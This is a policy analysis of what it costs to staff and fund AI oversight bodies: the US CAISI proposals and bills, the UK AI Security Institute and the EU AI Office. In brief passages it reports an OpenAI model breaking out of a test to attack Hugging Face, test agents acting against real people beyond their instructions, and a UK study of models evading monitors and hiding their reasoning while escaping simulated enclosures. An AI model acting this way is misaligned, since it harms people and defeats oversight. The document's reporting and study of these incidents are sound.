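That comparison is not much help, because $130 million for 700 employees works out to about $186,000 each, roughly half of what the two think tanks allow per person at CAISI. At their rates, $130 million would pay for about 370 people, and 700 people would cost about $240 million. FAS has described how big the laboratory might be but has not estimated its cost.

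The argument for using a contractor is that it could hire faster and pay more than the federal cap allows, because its employees are not civil servants. FAS writes that AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the cap, and pay senior researchers at least five times as much as the cap. With the cap at $195,200, that means about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers. A contractor could legally match those offers, but the government would be paying for them. Hiring 100 new PhDs at the industry rate would cost about $20 million a year more in pay than hiring them at the cap.

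FAS hopes that the laboratory would not have to match industry salaries. Many leading researchers have looked for university jobs that pay far less so that they can choose their own problems and publish the results. FAS's hope is plausible for research jobs, but it is less clear how many of these researchers would want to run the same safety tests on every new model.

The laboratory's costs would also come on top of CAISI's. Federal rules allow an agency to sponsor such a centre only if the agency has enough expertise to judge the centre's work, and FAS expects CAISI to provide that expertise. Setting up a new centre also takes time. The Commerce Department awarded the contract for its cybersecurity centre 17 months after the first public notice. Congress would therefore have to fund CAISI properly while the laboratory is being set up, and continue funding it afterwards.

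A 2026 memo, which appears with FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, proposes avoiding the delay by using existing centres. It concerns Executive Order 14409, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's hacking abilities are serious enough for the government to ask for early access. Contractor-run centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, would test the models, and the NSA would still make the decision. FAS suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

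The difference between first-year and later costs implies a setup cost of $10 million to $25 million, less than a tenth of what CAISI+ would need. The centres already have secure rooms and staff with security clearances. But the two sums do not buy the same protection, because a site fit for classified work may still be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a leading model's weights.

This memo is also the only one of the FAS and CNAS proposals to estimate how many tests its budget would fund. A staff of 38 to 58 would carry out about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, at $1.3 million to $1.7 million each. Of these staff, 20 to 30 would run the tests, 12 to 18 would build secure computing systems and 6 to 10 would write reports. FAS calls the staffing figures "very general and hypothetical" and says that the Defense Department would have to make a formal cost estimate. Even so,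 a legislator could compare the 15 to 30 evaluations with the number of frontier models that companies release each year to judge whether the budget is roughly the right size.

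## Figures in congressional bills and the President's budget request

Proposed federal funding for overseeing frontier AI in the US ranges from nothing to $100 million a year. The President's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would give CAISI $27 million. Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would authorize $20 million a year, and a broader draft that he wrote with a Democrat would have authorized $100 million a year. Their most recent bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a new regulator with a long list of duties but authorizes no money for it.

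The table converts each amount into a number of staff by dividing it by $456,000, the cost per person in the Institute for Progress estimate, including computing, contracts and overhead.

| Proposal | Fiscal years | Amount a year | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's budget request | 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 2027–2032 | $20 million | 44 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 2027–2029 | $100 million | 219 |
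| FRONTIER Act | – | None | – |

The rate seems about right, at least for the budget request. NIST planned to add 34 posts to a staff of roughly 30, for a total of about 64.

### The President's request for fiscal 2027

NIST wants to add $16 million to CAISI's $11 million base, with $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST also sets a target, which few of the other proposals do. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five.

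The extra $16 million would pay for four more reports in the first year, at $4 million each, and seven more in 2029, at about $2.3 million each. These per-report figures overstate the cost of a test, because the same people also do unpublished testing and write guidelines. The FAS memo on contractor-run centres gives a cost of $1.3 million to $1.7 million for a single evaluation.

Eight reports is still a small number, enough for one on each of the seven leading American companies and one for the rest of the world, although NIST wants the same money to cover Chinese models too. The number of published reports is also a poor measure of the centre's work, because the administration can block publication while testing continues at the same pace. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, though findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3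 came out later.

Of the 34 posts NIST proposed, 29 are technical, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence. The other five are a program manager, an analyst and three support staff. The list includes no lawyers or investigators. No post has "biologist" in its title, although NIST lists biological threats among the reasons for the increase. CNAS, by contrast, wanted ten biology experts. NIST may expect to hire biologists under a general title such as research scientist, or to rely on other agencies.

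The request has no separate line for computing. Equipment, equipment maintenance, and communications and utilities together come to $4.1 million, or about a quarter of the increase. Some of that will be for ordinary office needs, but the $2.1 million for outside services could also include some rented computing. The Institute for Progress and CNAS both allowed about 8% for computing, and NIST's plan is another reason to think that share is low.

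The annual cost of salaries and benefits would also rise by about $1.7 million in the second year, once all 34 people were in place, so CAISI would need either a larger budget or fewer contracts.

Gates and Szakal (2026) give slightly different figures in *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from NIST's budget office. They put the increase at $17 million and the total at $28 million, most likely because they used the growth in NIST's whole AI budget, from $56 million to $73 million. About $0.9 million of that growth is an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, not only CAISI's.

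NIST requested an increase for only one programme, CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) shows NIST's total funding falling from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two-thirds of that fall comes from dropping one-off projects added by members of Congress, and the other cuts total about $330 million. The quantum programme would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. NIST planned to keep all the posts in those two programmes and to cut contracts, grants and equipment, so CAISI could still ask their scientists for help. The administration gave CAISI a higher priority than anything else at NIST, but its request for CAISI was less than a third of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks the administration's own AI plan requires.

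### How the House arrived at $20 million

The AI Security and Innovation Act authorizes $20 million for CAISI. According to Transformer, that was the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and a procedural rule stops bills from authorizing more for an agency than its ceiling. The figure therefore reflects House procedure and is almost no guide to what the work costs.

The rule explains why the bill's sponsor called its figure insufficient. Roll Call reports that he offered his $100 million amendment in committee and then withdrew it, but Transformer's sources said the rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. In either case, the committee never voted on the larger figure.

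The chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he wanted to authorize CAISI in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", and promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. Obernolte expected to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill was ready for the full House. The committee then approved the bill unanimously. It might not have approved a bill that exceeded the ceiling, so it was reasonable to settle for $20 million and debate the amount later. The figure is therefore not Congress's estimate of what CAISI needs.

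The bill would authorize $7 million less than the President requested for the same year. CAISI does not need an authorization to receive money, and Congress has funded it without one for several years. An authorization can still limit funding, because House rules let members object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount, though the House often waives those rules.

The amount would also stay at $20 million for six years. If pay rose by 3% a year, $20 million would buy about 14% less labour in 2032 than in 2027, and computing needs would probably grow over that period.

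With $20 million, CAISI could employ about 44 people, roughly 50% more than it seems to have now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the centre could do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". But some of the money might go to new work. On the same day, the committee approved other bills that would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, support standards for tracing the origin of digital content, and test ways to document AI models. CAISI's staff would be obvious candidates for at least some of this work.

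The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers and funding. The study could supply the estimate that Obernolte lacked in June, but Congress would get it only after passing a law that sets the amount through 2032.

### The cap on technical experts

Obernolte's other withdrawn amendment would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. A limit on how many people an agency can recruit under special hiring authority can matter as much as its budget.

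Mahmood (2026) suggests a similar programme for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. It would copy a Pentagon scheme under which officials can skip the federal hiring rules and pay selected experts more than the usual range. Each agency head or chief AI officer could hire up to 20 people this way.

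Twenty experts would be nearly half of the 44 staff that CAISI could afford on $20 million, which is probably enough for the posts that are hardest to fill. On $100 million, they would be fewer than one in ten of its 219 staff. The two amendments that Obernolte withdrew would therefore work best together. If Congress raised the budget to $100 million but kept a low cap on such experts, CAISI might have money for senior testers but no practical way to hire them. A percentage of the centre's staff would be a better limit than a fixed number, since nobody knows how large the centre will become.

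### The $100 million draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is dated June 2, three weeks before the committee's vote. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, let it pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale, and given it fairly broad powers to charge fees.

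Much of the work in the draft is similar to what CAISI already does. The centre would test American and foreign systems, track how quickly foreign competitors adopt AI, help other agencies run their own evaluations, and hold two meetings a year. It would also develop tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content, and build teams that help defend AI systems against attack.

The largest addition is a system of private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers of frontier models would have to hire one, and CAISI would license the auditors, oversee them and analyse their reports. CAISI would need lawyers and auditors as well as testers for this work, so the draft would have moved it some way towards checking companies' claims and enforcing rules, which it hardly does today.

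The $100 million looks sufficient for this, though not generous. If the Institute for Progress is right that the tasks in the administration's AI plan need $84 million, $16 million would remain for the audit system, enough for about 35 people. The draft would cover few companies, because it applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $50 million in the previous year. Some duties apply only to those that took in more than $500 million. Thirty-five people could probably keep up with a dozen such companies and their auditors.

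The difficult part would be judging the auditors' conclusions. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping with weapons or escaping human control. Auditors would assess whether a developer had reduced such risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about that. To tell whether an auditor's judgement was sound, CAISI would need people senior enough to argue with both the auditor and the developer, and these are the people it finds hardest to hire.

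The draft never became a formal bill. Transformer reports that most Democrats found its provision overriding state AI laws too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately, including the section on CAISI.

### The FRONTIER Act's duties and deadlines

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. It keeps the audit system but does not mention CAISI. It assigns most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions and has no section setting up an office. It authorizes no appropriations, gives no special hiring authority, and allows only limited fees.

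The table lists the main duties, with a rough guess at the staff they would need. The guess is based on three assumptions that don't come from the bill: each set of rules takes four people (a lawyer, an economist and two technical specialists), two people follow each of the seven leading American companies, and five people keep one desk open around the clock for incident reports.

| Duty | Work involved | Staff |
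|---|---|---|
| Set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks | One set of rules | 4 |
| Set rules for private auditors, covering applications, conflicts of interest, the content of assessments, and loss of license | One set of rules | 4 |
| Define which changes to a model or framework oblige a developer to report again | One set of rules | 4 |
| Create confidential channels for reports of incidents and catastrophic risks, and review every report | One set of rules and a 24-hour desk | 9 |
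| Prescribe disclosure statements for large developers and collect fees | One set of rules | 4 |
| Receive frameworks, transparency reports and audits, including passages withheld from the public | Two people per company | 14 |
| License auditors, review which models the law covers, and advise on emergency orders | The rule-writers take this over later | – |
| **Total** | | **39** |

At the Institute for Progress's figure of $351,360 per person, 39 people would cost about $14 million a year. The true staff and cost could easily be half or double that. Even half would be about 20 people and $7 million a year, and the office has no authorized budget.

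The deadlines make the shortage worse, because the Under Secretary would have to issue the regulations and set up the reporting channels within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Federal agencies normally publish a draft rule, wait a month or two for comments and respond to them before issuing the final version, so the staff would need to have drafts ready within about three months. NIST's request for CAISI assumes that a new post stays empty for an average of three months in its first year. If the Under Secretary hired at that speed, the typical rule-writer would arrive when the draft was due. Staff borrowed from other offices could start sooner, but those offices have their own work to do.

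The count above also includes no staff to test models. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could, after consulting the Under Secretary, issue an emergency order restricting or suspending a model, even one that its developer uses only internally. The company would probably challenge the order in court, and the government would need its own technical evidence that the model was dangerous. CAISI has people who can produce that evidence, so the obvious solution is to place CAISI under the Under Secretary. If the new office had to build its own testing team the size of the one in the Institute for Progress estimate, which also has 39 people, it would need another $14 million.

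Leaving the money out is defensible. A bill without a stated cost may be easier to pass, and Congress could still appropriate funds or the sponsors could add funding in committee. But the omission is riskier than in most unfunded bills because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. If the federal office could not keep up, states would be unable to fill the gap with new rules.

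The duties may also grow. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote and for new language on keeping models contained, after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If developers had to contain their models securely, the government would need staff who knew enough about containment to check whether they had.

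### What advocates asked for

Groups with different politics want CAISI to have more money. In an April 21, 2026 letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, 26 organisations asked Congress to maintain and increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not name a sum. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, whose signatories include AI safety groups such as FAR.AI, the centre-left think tank Third Way, the software company Workday, and a software trade association. The Institute for Progress also signed, and it published its own figures in May.

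Leaving out the number probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also made the letter less useful to appropriators, who have to specify an amount. The wording around the amount also matters. The 2026 instructions, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, used "up to", which set a maximum for CAISI, whereas "no less than" would have set a minimum and protected the centre if NIST had wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

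The right-leaning America First Policy Institute has proposed $50 million to $100 million for CAISI. Mahmood argues that Congress should authorize the centre, partly to protect its current mission from a future administration, and suggests $50 million for the U.S. Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. The money would cover a third of the salaries of 1,000 fellows, which implies a salary of about $150,000, close to what NIST planned to pay for its new posts. Taking ten fellows would save CAISI about $500,000 a year, which is useful but not enough to change the size of the centre.

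The supporters want a larger budget for different reasons. The coalition wants NIST to measure the risks of AI so that the public can trust it. Mahmood wants the government to see where AI is heading, test systems for national security, and remove regulations before they hold companies back. Both sides can support hiring more testers, since testing serves all these purposes. They would be less likely to agree on inspectors and lawyers, which may be why the requests for money have concentrated on CAISI while the FRONTIER Act's regulator still has none.

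### Fiscal 2027 appropriations in December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these figures by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for the Commerce Department and related agencies by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.3 billion for NIST, 29.6% less than in 2026, and no separate figure for CAISI. Gates and Szakal put the part for NIST's laboratories at $725.4 million, compared with $843.9 million in 2026 and $729.2 million in the request. NIST could still expand CAISI under the House bill, but it would have to cut other laboratories' funding slightly more than the administration had planned.

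The Senate's bill is larger overall, at $81.1 billion compared with the House's $77.3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies, and describes substantial extra spending on the 2030 census. CAISI's $27 million would be about 0.03% of either bill. Congress could easily afford it, but an item this small could be dropped in negotiations over the rest of the bill.

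Both committees have been much more generous to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. It received $235 million in 2026. The House bill would raise that to $450 million, and the Senate's to $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The increase alone is roughly seven to eight times CAISI's request. The bureau polices much more than AI models, but the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. A count of U.S. spending on controlling frontier AI would therefore have to include some of the bureau's budget as well as CAISI's.

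Agencies are operating under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Another stopgap is the most likely outcome, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The administration has reportedly suggested March 31 as its end date, and some Democrats prefer February. Stopgap laws generally keep agencies at their existing funding levels, though Congress can attach exceptions.

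Funding at the existing level would probably be a cut for CAISI. Its appropriation would stay at about $10 million a year, but the loan that supplemented it has run out. Unless some of the loan is unspent or NIST finds money elsewhere, the centre has about a third less than last year.

A delay until the end of March would also make the full $27 million hard to use, because half of the fiscal year would be over. If CAISI could start hiring on April 1 and took an average of three months to fill each post, its 34 new employees would do a total of about eight and a half years of work before October, compared with the 25 NIST had planned. CAISI could spend more on contractors and equipment instead, but contractors could not easily replace the permanent testers it wanted. The 2026 spending law was also late, as President Trump signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year.

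Even then, the money might not arrive promptly. The timeline in Gates and Szakal's slides includes an executive-branch review of NIST's spending plan after the law passes. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without stronger protections in the law, the administration could delay or redirect research funding. CAISI's funding may be at less risk than most of NIST's because the administration itself asked for the increase.

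Bills that have not become law when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so supporters of a larger CAISI would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control both chambers, and the University of Washington expects Senator Patty Murray to chair the Senate Appropriations Committee. Supporters could ask the new House majority to raise the $20 million ceiling before proposing the figure they think the work requires.

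## The UK AI Security Institute's budget and staff

Most American estimates draw on UK AISI because it already does, on a large scale, the kind of testing whose cost they estimate. The Institute for Progress used it to check its own staff numbers and total, FAS cited UK AISI's first £100 million, and press reports on CAISI usually compare the two bodies. The British government has committed UK AISI's budget to this work, whereas most of the American figures are proposals. The best-known British figure, £100 million, is the wrong one to use in these comparisons.

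### The first £100 million

Ministers announced the £100 million in April 2023, before the institute existed, as start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce that would help the country build and adopt AI. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest it in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services would begin within six months. Safety was one of several aims at first, but it had become the main one by June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the same £100 million as backing for a body that would lead "vital AI safety research".

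In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, UK AISI's original name. The science department, DSIT, kept two parts of the taskforce's mission: finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) does not divide the £100 million between the institute and the department, or between years. It commits the government to matching the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute can show it still needs the money. This suggests that the £100 million covered at least two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25.

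*Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, converts the £100 million to $126 million and calls it more than ten times what the American institute had. This exaggerates the gap, because the American institute's $10 million was for a single year. Spread over two years, the British money averages $63 million a year, about six times as much, and some of it may have paid for work unrelated to testing.

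### The budget since 2025

The institute's budget is £66 million for 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30. According to a footnote to DSIT's plans, the money is to "maintain current operations". If pay and prices rose by 3% a year, it would not quite do that, because £60 million would buy about 8% less in 2029–30 than in 2026–27.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to the institute's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this sum, but it describes another item as "£10 million per year", so the £120 million is presumably a total for several years. It would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year if spread over the three full financial years left in DSIT's plan, or to £84 million a year if spread over five years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI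 risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the new budget would be between $113 million and $134 million a year.

The larger funding figures from the same week include no money for UK AISI to test frontier models, though they are easy to mistake for its budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the Chancellor's funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. The security part of the package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

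Both budget ratios that the American press quotes fit these figures. ABC News's one-eighth is CAISI's $10 million divided by this year's £60 million (about $80 million). Transformer's "almost six times" is last year's £66 million (about $89 million) divided by the $15 million that includes CAISI's loan. Neither ratio includes the £120 million. If Congress keeps CAISI at $10 million, the British budget could soon be 11 to 13 times as large. The President's request of $27 million would reduce that to four or five times.

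### Staff and pay

DSIT had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023. Hogarth wrote in UK AISI's fourth progress report that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers eleven months later. DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. CAISI would probably also need two or three years to reach that size, even if Congress gave it all the money at once.

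The total headcount is less certain. News Times put it at roughly 100 in May 2026, but that is too low if the institute has more than 100 technical staff alone. Technical staff would make up about 80% of the CAISI that the Institute for Progress designed and about 73% of FAS's CAISI+. If UK AISI has a similar share of technical staff, it employs between 125 and 140 people.

The range of 125 to 140 staff also affects the third press ratio, Transformer's statement that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Nobody can check this properly, because the estimate of 30 staff for CAISI comes from the same ratio. If UK AISI has 125 to 140 staff, CAISI could have as many as 40 or 45 under that ratio. But CAISI's $15 million would have paid for only about 33 people at the Institute for Progress's rate, so the ratio may be closer to four, and "more than three times" is probably right.

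UK AISI pays technical staff a civil-service salary plus an allowance for their skills. In 2025 it advertised jobs paying £65,000 to £145,000, including the allowance. The top of that range is about $195,000, almost the same as the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. The institute has therefore hired more than 100 technical people with a pay ceiling no higher than CAISI's, and for much less than OpenAI was offering for its own evaluation team.

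This is mildly encouraging for CAISI, but the two bodies recruit in different markets. Engineers generally earn less in London than in San Francisco, so £145,000 is a better offer there than the equivalent in dollars would be in the United States. British ministers also designed the institute to borrow staff from companies and charities, and UK AISI describes itself as modelled on a start-up. An American centre that copied the salaries without the allowance or the freedom to hire would probably have fewer senior testers.

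### Spending per head

Two adjustments are necessary before comparing the institute's spending per person with the American estimates.

The first is for grants to outside researchers, which UK AISI puts at more than £15 million. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced one grant programme in May 2024, for research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Another, a £5 million fund, gives up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If the £15 million covers about three years, grants come to about £5 million a year.

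Computing is harder to adjust for. The institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, but DSIT (2025) counts their cost under the national research funding agency's budget. The £60 million therefore leaves out some of the computing the institute uses. It presumably includes any computing the institute buys itself, for which the table uses an assumed 8% of the budget, the share the American think tanks allowed.

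| | Annual amount | Per technical employee (100) | Per employee (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | £60.0 million | £600,000 ($805,000) | £480,000 ($644,000) |
| Without grants | £55.0 million | £550,000 ($738,000) | £440,000 ($590,000) |
| Without grants or computing | £50.2 million | £502,000 ($674,000) | £402,000 ($539,000) |

These per-employee figures are upper limits, since the institute has "over" 100 technical staff. Even so, $644,000 per employee is about 40% more than the $456,000 in the Institute for Progress estimate. Without grants and computing, the difference is still about 40%, at $539,000 against $386,000. The gap would close only if the institute had about 175 employees.

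Salaries can't account for the difference. If 125 people earned an average of £105,000, the middle of the advertised range, they would cost about £24 million, assuming benefits and overhead bring the total to 1.8 times salary. Grants and computing at the assumed rates would raise that to £33 million, leaving about £27 million for other spending. Some of this probably goes to outside contractors. The institute may also spend far more than 8% on computing, which would be another sign that the American estimates allow too little for it.

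At the UK institute's rate of $644,000 per employee, the 184 staff in the Institute for Progress's estimate would cost about $118 million a year instead of $84 million. The FAS plan for CAISI+ would cost $838,000 per technical employee, which is close to what the UK already spends.

### What the money produces

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year. DSIT was still citing that figure in July 2026, so the current total is probably higher. Dividing the institute's £60 million budget by 15 gives £4 million, or $5.4 million, per system, but much of the budget pays for research and building new tests. Fifteen evaluations at the cost given in FAS's memo on contractor-run centres would use a little over a quarter of the budget.

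Developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card or model card. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that the companies find UK AISI's tests useful. It is weaker evidence about CAISI, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately and the companies decide what goes into the cards.

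The institute also follows the field as a whole. It found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, so other governments can save part of the cost of building their own.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, is an example of work that a small team running standard tests could not have done. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the written reasoning in which it plans them. The institute found that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to.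 When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected when it warned of them in May.

To see such a trend, the institute had to test unreleased models from several companies in comparable ways for months. The paper has eight authors. If they had all worked on nothing else from May to December, their share of the budget would have been about £2.2 million, excluding the colleagues who ran the underlying tests. That seems cheap for a government deciding whether to trust the companies' monitoring.

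In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their instructions. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and put several teams to work on security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By October 1 it could resume most testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So an institute with more than 100 technical staff went at least a month without some of its most important tests. CNAS's plan for CAISI includes ten information security specialists, and this incident suggests there would be enough work for them. None of the American estimates includes money for such a pause.

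### Limits as a yardstick

UK AISI mainly tracks AI progress and tests models, the same two jobs as CAISI. Its founding document states that it "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions. Its budget is a good guide to the cost of testing but a poor guide to the cost of a regulator, because it has no inspectors who can demand a company's records and no lawyers preparing penalties.

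Like CAISI, the institute depends on companies to give it access to closed models voluntarily, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and the institute has since reached agreements with the major developers. If a law required access, testing might not cost more, but the government would need extra staff to deal with refusals and disputes.

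Some of the institute's influence has little to do with money, so CAISI would not gain it just by matching its budget. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, and the institute is to join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

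According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's work before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. A larger testing budget would not have solved the problem, because the institute had no power to make xAI change the product. That power belongs to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act with its own staff and budget.

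## Staffing for bodies that enforce AI law: the EU AI Office, New York and California

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the developers of frontier models, test the models and fine the companies. About 71 people work in the two units that do this. New York and California have also passed laws on frontier developers, but their agencies mainly receive reports, which takes far fewer staff.

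### The AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, a wider category than frontier models, and puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The AI Office alone enforces these rules, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). National authorities oversee most other uses of AI.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office's powers are meant to escalate. The office starts by asking for technical documents and summaries of the training data. If these are not enough, or if its panel of outside scientists issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer must provide access, including to source code. If the office then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model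 or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would be more than €9 billion.

Each step needs different people. Lawyers and policy staff can read documents, but an evaluation needs testers, and an order to withdraw a model has to survive a legal challenge from a company with far more lawyers than the office has. The Commission can instead accept commitments the company offers, make them binding and close the matter. That could avoid years of litigation, though officials would still have to know enough to tell a useful commitment from an empty one.

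Some gaps come from the law's scope rather than from staffing. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

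### Staff and budget

The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only about half of them enforce the law. The European Commission lists six units in the office, and four of them work on matters such as robotics, health and innovation policy. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 people in the other two, which cover regulation and safety.

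In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counts 36 people in the safety unit, while the Commission says there are over 40. Vacancies or temporary staff could explain the difference. With either figure, the regulation unit would have roughly 30 to 35 people.

The EU AI Office took two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). By December it had about 85. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to 160 (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). In 2026 it still gave its staff count as "more than 140".

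Transformer gives several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, which is lightly taxed but far below what AI companies pay. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance hiring across the 27 nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since been appointed.

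The best-known figure for the EU AI Office's budget is €46.5 million ($55 million), which Transformer attributes to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Transformer compares it with the first £100 million for the British institute, but the comparison is weak because it isn't clear that either figure covers a single year. The Commission's own costing of new posts is a better guide to annual spending.

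### The Commission's estimate of 53 posts

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that would give the AI Office more work. The office would supervise AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot built on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would also run a "sandbox" in which companies can try out new systems under supervision. The financial statement attached to the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that these tasks need 53 FTEs, of which 15 would come from the office's existing staff and 38 would be new.

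| Cost (€ million) | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 contract staff and seconded national experts | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| 5 officials | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Other administrative costs | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Operational spending | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **4.11** | **7.75** |
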